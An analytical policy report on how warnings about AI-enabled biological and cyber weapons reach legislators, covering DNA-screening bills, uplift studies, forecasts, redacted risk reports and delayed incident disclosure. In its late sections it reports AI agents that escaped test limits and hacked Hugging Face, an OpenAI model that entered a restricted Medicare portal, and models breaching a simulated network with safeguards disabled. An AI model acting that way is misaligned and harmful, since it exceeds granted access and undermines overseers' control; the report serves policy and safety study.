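
- S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.
- S. 4363 would make the next official biodefence threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology.
- S. 3952 would require a study of safeguards against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
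- H.R. 3029 would fund research on technical standards for DNA security.

California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require screening within the state. A signatory of the open letter argued in The Scientist for a single federal standard instead. According to CRS's description of the federal bills, their sponsors treat AI's contribution as something to investigate or guard against, so they did not need to show that AI outperforms anyone.

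Presidents acted on DNA screening before Congress did. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to a federal screening framework in 2024. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months to produce the policy of 5 November 2026, which requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. CRS says the policy takes account of the convergence of AI and biology. The policy came five months after the open letter, but Trump had given the instruction more than a year before the letter, so the letter can at most have sped it up.

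Screening was a poor test of whether exaggeration changes policy, because its supporters could justify it without relying on claims about AI. DNA companies founded a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and the signatories of the open letter wrote that support for the measure "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Mandatory screening could be sensible even if every headline about bioweapons being "too easy" was wrong. The case for a law restricting AI models would depend much more on the disputed claims. CRS pointed out in July that the letter's proposals would place duties on DNA companies and none on the developers of AI models.

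Official language about AI and weapons has stayed fairly conditional. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan said that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a guide for policymakers from a Washington research institute, quotes that sentence at the top. A few lines below, its own summary says that "the falling barriers to bioterrorism are set to accelerate", which presents the possibility the government described as a trend already under way.

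### Bill Gates's letter

On 4 December 2026 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked members of the incoming Congress to pass a set of AI measures in their first hundred days. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he begins with AI in general and writes that it is "impossible to overstate" the technology's impact, which, taken literally, would mean that no claim about that impact could be exaggerated.

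His warning about weapons comes later. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the abilities that make AI useful in biology "can also help bad actors attack Americans at an unprecedented scale". Gates had been more specific in January, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a greater danger than a natural pandemic was that a "non-government group" would use "open source AI tools" to design a weapon. Open-source tools matter because users can download them and remove the safeguards. The December warning is broader, covering any hostile actor and any kind of AI, and it describes the harm as unprecedented.

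Gates supported the warning with Anthropic's September report. Faisal writes that the report described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. One was a researcher who spent weeks on avian influenza, and another was concealing their identity while working on toxins for a national programme. CRS had told Congress about the same report less than three weeks earlier. Faisal's summary omits two conditions that CRS kept, so its readers would probably picture five would-be attackers. Some of the details are alarming even with those conditions, and a scientist on a secret state programme may be more dangerous than an amateur, but defending against such a programme is different from defending against bioterrorism.

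Most of the coverage barely mentioned weapons. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) listed Gates's seven requests in his order, with defences against cyber and biological attack last. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) led with jobs and did not mention biological threats until the final item of a list. The summary line of *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) was about job losses on the scale of the Great Depression. A legislator would have thought Gates was writing about bioterrorism from Faisal's headline and about unemployment from the others, though the letter covers both. The larger outlets followed Gates's order of priorities, so they attenuated the weapons claim while representing the letter as a whole faithfully.

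### A resignation as a signal

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues included resignations on grounds of conscience among events with high signal value. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to AI risk had surged.

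That fits the 1988 paper's prediction but is weak support for it. Anthropic published its report on biological misuse in the same month, so either event could have caused the surge in attention, and the surge doesn't show what people concluded about the company's managers. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, had resigned in May 2024 and written publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The press covered his departure widely, but Congress passed no law on the subject. If conscience alone gave a resignation its signal value, Leike's should have had about as much as Coxon's. By 2026 the public had seen far more capable AI, and a warning from inside a company may simply have confirmed what many people already feared.

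The resignation's effect on what Congress read about weapons is easier to check. When CRS updated its brief in November, its analysts added Anthropic's report but did not mention Coxon. Faisal's account of Gates's letter also mentions the report but not the resignation. These omissions make sense because a resignation gives an analyst no new evidence about what a model can do in a laboratory. Coxon may have made legislators more willing to listen, but the claims they heard about weapons came from other people.

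### Was amplification the rule?

The ratings below are for fidelity only. "High" means a reader would come away with the original claim and its main conditions, and "low" means they would come away with a different claim.

| Claim | First document | Next step | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules (2022) | Clear that nobody made them | Kuiken: fairly high; keeps "predicted" but not that none was made | Office of Senator Ossoff: low; "create" is ambiguous, and a chemical study supports DNA checks |
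| Classroom exercise (2023) | Conclusion goes well beyond the exercise | Kuiken's summary: the general idea of lower barriers, without the exercise | Congressional Research Service: the same idea, as "uplift" |
| Amodei's forecast (2023) | Period and condition both stated | Foundation for American Innovation's open letter: low; milder and undated | Office of Senator Ossoff: exact quotation from the open letter, without its caveat |
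| AI and virologists (2025) | A written test | Pannu: high; Foundation for American Innovation's open letter: fairly high | Headlines: low and louder; Congressional Research Service: claim absent |

Claims generally lost detail as they were passed on. This often made them stronger, but the effect depended on who was repeating them. Headline writers made the virologist claim much stronger, while CRS left it out. Ossoff made the danger seem more settled by cutting a caveat, but he also cut the most striking number in the drug-discovery study. The boldest claim, that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, came from the scientists who ran the exercise.

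This differs from the 1990s, when people repeated the anthrax estimate of millions of deaths without its conditions. None of these four claims came with a death toll, which may be why no single image or figure dominated. Congress also had an active research office and at least one witness who qualified her claims in writing. But people were still repeating all four claims in some form months or years later, so these cases cannot show how often a warning about AI and weapons disappears before any legislator hears it.

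## How well do the claims match the evidence on AI and weapons?

The claim that AI outperforms virologists is close to what researchers measured. But they measured answers to written questions, and an attacker has to do much more than answer questions. Researchers have four ways of studying how much AI helps:

- In a *written test*, an AI model answers questions about biology, and researchers compare its score with those of experts. The result concerns knowledge only.
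- In a *planning exercise*, volunteers write plans for an imaginary attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. Specialists grade the plans, but nobody finds out whether they would work.
- In a *laboratory trial*, volunteers carry out real procedures on harmless material, again with or without AI. This is the most direct measure of uplift, but it takes months, and companies release new models in the meantime.
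- In a *forecasting survey*, experts estimate how likely an attack or epidemic is. It yields a probability of harm, but the number is a matter of judgement.

A fourfold gain on a written test and a 1.4-fold gain in a laboratory measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, advises against comparing such figures directly and recommends reporting results separately for users with different levels of expertise.

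### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists helped write and review them, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model's results, the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

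Each question presents several statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues. On the 107 questions that need no image, they scored only 21.1 percent, partly because of this format. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 75 percent of the time will get a five-statement question right only 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). At 85 percent per statement, that rises to 44 percent. A model can therefore score nearly twice as high as an expert while being only moderately better informed.

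In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners can use this knowledge by giving 57 people difficult written and programming tasks in biology. People with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards. The chatbots often did better alone than beginners did using them, so people were overruling good answers or failing to draw them out.

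The gain is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison with experts is less reliable. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the multiple-choice and short written tasks. All participants also knew whether they had access to AI, which can affect how hard people try.

A low score on a written test is stronger evidence that an AI model can't help someone make a weapon than a high score is that it can. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work would probably teach it poorly, so companies could treat a low score as reassuring. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the model's advice, and most leading models now score higher than the experts.

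### Planning exercises

The first controlled experiments tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The RAND Corporation randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The graders' scores showed no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64, which means that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND observed about 64 times in 100. With so few teams, though, RAND could have missed a moderate effect.

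OpenAI's study of January 2024 was larger, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some people in each group used only the internet, and the rest also used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies gave legislators in 2024 reason to doubt that chatbots made much difference, but they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

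Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, published a more careful exercise in July 2026. Participants with at most some college training in the relevant science planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had an AI model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third began with the search engine and revised its plans with AI the next day. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which group had written them.

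Some of the AI-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert teacher's instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. High ratings alone don't show uplift, because a search engine may already lead people to instructions that are nearly as good. The radiological result also doesn't match the debate in Congress, where most of the claims have been about biology.

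Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview suggests that people with training may gain more. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Both companies tested their own products, and the tasks and scoring differed, so their results do not show that one model is more dangerous than the other.

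### The laboratory trial

The largest public laboratory trial was run by Active Site, a non-profit, in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet with AI blocked. The models' biological safety filters were off.

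Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a stockroom list. Assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

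This result is less reassuring than it may seem. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4 percent of the AI group and 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their pooled estimate, calculated after the fact, is that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to a substantial increase.

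The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). The gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but that was one of several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

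The trial may exaggerate or understate the real danger, and Luca Righetti, who helped run it, argued in his essay for METR that nobody yet knows which. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all materials, and they simplified some tasks, so an attacker would face more obstacles. But 40 percent of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks. Righetti also pointed out that four new leading models came out during the trial.

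Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped build the virology test, reviewed the participants' chat records and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A 2026 model gave the right advice on points where a 2025 model had been wrong. The trial therefore can't support a claim that today's AI is useless to a beginner, but only another trial could show how many more people would finish if they had better advice.

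### Can AI replace practical experience?

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made it central to *Barriers to Bioweapons*, her 2014 book on state weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo. Experienced scientists make small adjustments that they never write down, so a newcomer can follow a protocol exactly and still fail without knowing why. She argued that organisation matters too, because specialists have to work together and learn from one another's mistakes, and the secrecy of a weapons programme makes this harder. Aum's failure, despite its money and scientists, fits her account.

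The argument implies that attackers do not lack text, which is a chatbot's main product. Scientists at SecureBio disagree. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a weak safeguard.

The trial offers some support to each side. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. But very few people finished all three core tasks, even with a good laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some practical knowledge is easier to learn from video than from text. AI often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, so much of the difficulty in that task was bad information. Better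 models can correct bad information more easily than they can make up for a lack of manual skill.

Robots may make manual laboratory skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, code from an OpenAI model made a robot assemble DNA correctly. Longer procedures still fail often. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a robot completed a 20-step laboratory task in 66 percent of runs and a 31-step task in 58 percent. The system also relied on people to review requirements and teach it missing skills.

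None of these experiments tested Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation. Participants worked alone on separate tasks, with no need to hide, recruit specialists or produce anything in large quantities. AI might help with some of that, but the evidence on tutoring and robots doesn't show that it does.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Suppose a future trial did find a large effect. How much more likely would an attack become? Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model to answer this for one danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He left out states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. In simplified form, his calculation is:

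*yearly chance of an epidemic = people able to do it × share who try each year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic*

Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people now have the ability, after allowing for defences that would stop some attackers. His estimated yearly risk of 0.15 percent implies roughly one attempt every 130 years, with a one-in-five chance that each causes an epidemic.

He then imagined a trial in which AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and supposed that AI could also help write satisfactory attack plans. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to about 981,000. Attempts would come about every 19 years, and the yearly risk would rise sevenfold, to about 1 percent, if nobody added safeguards. The risk rises less than the number of capable people because he assumed that the newly capable would be less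 inclined to attack than trained biologists. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

Righetti's risk estimate is very uncertain. His 90 percent range for the present risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, a factor of 70. His ranges for the number of capable people and for the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic span factors of about 18 and 4. If these two varied independently, their combined range would span a factor of only about 25, so much of the remaining uncertainty must come from how many people would try. A laboratory trial can't measure that, and there are very few historical cases. The size of the epidemic adds even more uncertainty to the expected deaths, because his range for it runs from 100,000 deaths to 10 million. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave median risks of 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario,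 but they started from his framework, so their estimates were not an independent check.

Active Site's trial did not find the effect that Righetti imagined. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's 6.6 percent. But at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, AI could have raised the completion rate to 2.62 times the internet group's, a gain of just over ten points. The trial therefore doesn't quite rule out an effect of the size he feared, even for mid-2025 models, although its tasks were easier than making influenza.

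### Too slow on capability, too high on harm

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI had acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

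Most participants did not expect AI to reach the virologists' level until after 2030, but it had already done so by the time the institute published the survey. A second survey suggests that, although these experts badly underestimated AI, they did not underestimate the danger.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, well above the actual 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of good predictions, were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 percent. After hearing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left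 it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. These estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

People can make both mistakes because the questions are different. Test scores are hard to predict because the software improves every few months, and many biologists had probably formed their view on older models. Predicting harm means combining many steps that could each fail. If an attack took six steps and each had a 70 percent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed only 12 percent of the time, yet anyone who pictures the steps one by one will find each plausible. Specialists may also forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner, which would explain the virologists' forecasts.

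The second panel also gives a reason to doubt the first panel's 1.5 percent. AI had already passed the virology test when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the panels and questions differed and the earlier figure assumed other abilities as well. But a legislator who hears that experts expect a fivefold rise should know that a later group, asked when one of the conditions was already met, did not predict such a rise.

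They did think a larger laboratory effect would matter. If a future trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the risk would roughly double, to 0.7 percent.

### Cyberattacks are easier to test

Researchers can let an AI attack a simulated company network and rebuild it for the next attempt, but they can't release a pathogen to find out whether AI helped someone make it. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the results of its hardest such network test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the simulated network in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

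Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, with safeguards off. The five hours in that headline are less than a third of the median, so they presumably come from an unusually fast run.

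AISI published the limits of the test along with the result:

- It disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the same performance.
- The network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and one standard Windows defence was off.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.
- A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
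- The models had one narrow goal, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

Most of these made the models' task easier than a real attack, but some omissions made it harder, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. This is evidence about ability rather than intent, but it is much stronger than the evidence from any planning exercise in biology, since the models carried out an attack instead of describing one.

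Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI's cyber capability would grow, but they discovered their error sooner. AISI measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Forecasts of cyber capability can be tested and corrected within months, while the biologists' estimates of epidemic risk may never be tested this way.

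### Grading the claims

These grades are based on evidence available in early December 2026. A claim graded "untested" may still be true, and several of the grades could change with one good experiment.

| Claim | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms virologists on written questions in their own fields | Supported | A retest in which experts had more time and could work in teams |
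| AI makes beginners much more accurate on written biology tasks | Supported | A larger study that found little gain |
| AI helps beginners with laboratory work | Partly supported: more progress, but no more people finishing | A trial of 2026 models with enough people to detect a moderate effect |
| AI gives beginners no practical help | Partly supported, and only for finishing the core tasks with 2025 models | The same trial |
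| AI helps trained biologists to plan an attack | Partly supported, by a company's test of its own model | Independent tests, and laboratory trials with specialists |
| Anyone with a chatbot can make a biological weapon | Untested as a whole; the 2025 trial counts against it | A trial on harmless material that included obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory |
| AI has raised the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold | Untested: a conditional judgement by experts | Better evidence on how many people would try |
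| AI can break into a well-defended company network unaided | Partly supported, in simulation | The same test with live defenders and a realistic network |

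## Which warnings are weakened or lost before legislators hear them?

The claims about AI and weapons discussed so far all reached Congress in some form. Other warnings arrive months late or without the evidence behind them, and some never arrive. Smoking and radon are the classic attenuated risks, which people could read about but did little to address. Information about the hazards of weapons and advanced AI is often not public, because the few people who know the facts are keeping them private or have not yet noticed the problem.

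### Secrecy

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak from the plant and said so in 1980, but much of its evidence was secret, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

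Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work on a scale that surprised Western analysts. The British and American governments still said little in public. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, since an open accusation could have weakened him and endangered arms control talks. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Ken Alibek discussed it on television six years later. Because Soviet officials had hidden the programme to deceive other countries, even an honest and competent witness could have badly misinformed a legislator who asked about it in 1988. Small efforts can stay hidden too. No outsider recognised Aum Shinrikyo's early anthrax attacks as attacks until after the Tokyo subway attack.

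A current example is the US administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Officials finished it around the start of August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

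On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it withheld the seven-page framework itself under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and privileged discussions within the government.

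The refusal does not bind Congress, because the Act gives officials no authority to withhold anything from it, and a committee can request or subpoena the seven pages. The refusal most affects independent experts, who could otherwise tell a committee whether the tests are any good. The framework is not itself a warning, so its secrecy does not prove that anyone has suppressed one. But if outsiders don't know which dangerous abilities officials look for, or what result would make officials object to a release, they won't notice when a bad result goes unreported.

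### Commercial redaction

The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Such estimates affect how long legislators think they have before AI systems become much more capable. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public statement with the private version, which the evaluation organisation METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

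In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two", which would also be true of 1.2. The public wording showed that the estimate was below two but left out the estimate itself and the uncertainty about it.

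METR then published its own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

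The unredacted part of METR's report was mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this analysis puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A sceptical legislator could fairly pick a low figure from that range, without knowing what else had persuaded METR. In a commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence was stronger. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't be sure that it would make the finding more alarming.

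Companies do not always use this power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The terms let Anthropic redact or veto the review, but Anthropic removed nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic cut most heavily where a competitor could learn the most, which is consistent with the reason it gave.

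### Delay

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The public heard about it two weeks after that.

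OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody believed "at this stage" that it had accessed personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that he nevertheless complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. The absence of serious harm is a reason for calm, but it does not explain the 84-day delay. Emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays in Canberra as well.

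Legislators in the United States and Britain were asking about incidents of this kind before OpenAI notified Australia. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), dated 2 September, he complained that neither company had been as open as he had asked. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), concerned OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September about an intrusion that had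 happened a month before the Hugging Face hack.

A warning can also be late because nobody has spotted the problem. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment for weapons of known types, though the risk rating rose no higher than "low". An aide who told a legislator in the spring that these safeguards were working would have accurately repeated the company's account but still been partly wrong. Although the gap affected safeguards against weapons, it was one disclosure in a 186-page report.

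### Loss of expert staff

Someone in government has to recognise the importance of technical warnings and explain them to legislators. Congress lost part of its ability to do this in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, whose anthrax estimate was widely repeated without its conditions. The office cost about $20 million a year. The new Republican majority wanted to show that Congress could cut its own budget, and critics thought other agencies could do the office's work. The Government Accountability Office later rebuilt some of the capacity, and the Congressional Research Service still writes briefs, though they are much shorter than the office's reports.

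The White House has lost biosecurity specialists more recently. Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy there in 2022, but by mid-2025 journalists reported that it had hardly any staff. In May 2025, the administration sharply cut the staff of the National Security Council. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, called this "right-sizing" and said it would return the council to its original purpose. Gerald Parker, who led the council's biosecurity work, resigned in July.

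A second biosecurity policy was also late. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 120 days to replace the rules for risky research on pathogens. The White House released the new policy in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, about ten months after the deadline. A shortage of specialists is a likely cause, but disagreement about the rules could also have caused the delay. Both this policy and the DNA screening policy eventually appeared. It is harder to find out whether the missing staff would have taken other warnings to the president or Congress, because there is no record of the memos they would have written.

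### Competition for attention

In 2001 the CIA's warnings about al-Qaeda reached the president in daily intelligence briefs that legislators did not receive. Between 20 January and 10 September the briefs contained more than 40 items related to Osama bin Laden, according to the commission that later investigated the 11 September attacks. The 6 August item, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", mentioned hijackings and roughly 70 related FBI investigations. The next day the CIA sent a wider circle of officials a version with the same title that left out both.

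Senior officials were thinking more about hostile states, especially Iraq, and about missile defence. Richard Clarke, still the White House's counterterrorism chief, had asked in January for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, which took place on 4 September. The officials' explanation was that the summer's warnings gave no date or target and mostly pointed to attacks abroad. President George W. Bush told the commission that he had understood the August item as historical. Still, a warning about a state would probably have needed less detail to get a meeting, because it would have matched what the administration already expected.

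### When publication would help an attacker

Some information ought to stay private. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in it. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said they had informed the government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

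The case for restriction is strong, because a published weakness can serve as instructions for attackers and organisations may need years to replace their encryption. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a foreign intelligence service may know about a weakness when legislators do not. For now, legislators have to take on trust that the findings are serious but not urgent.

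The US government has used secret evidence to make both sound and doubtful accusations. In 1980 it correctly blamed a Soviet military plant for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible, led a team there in 1992 and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a toxin weapon, which became known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings, and several laboratories could not confirm the toxins. The government never withdrew the accusation, but many specialists think it was mistaken. Members of Congress at the time had no good way to tell which accusation was sound.

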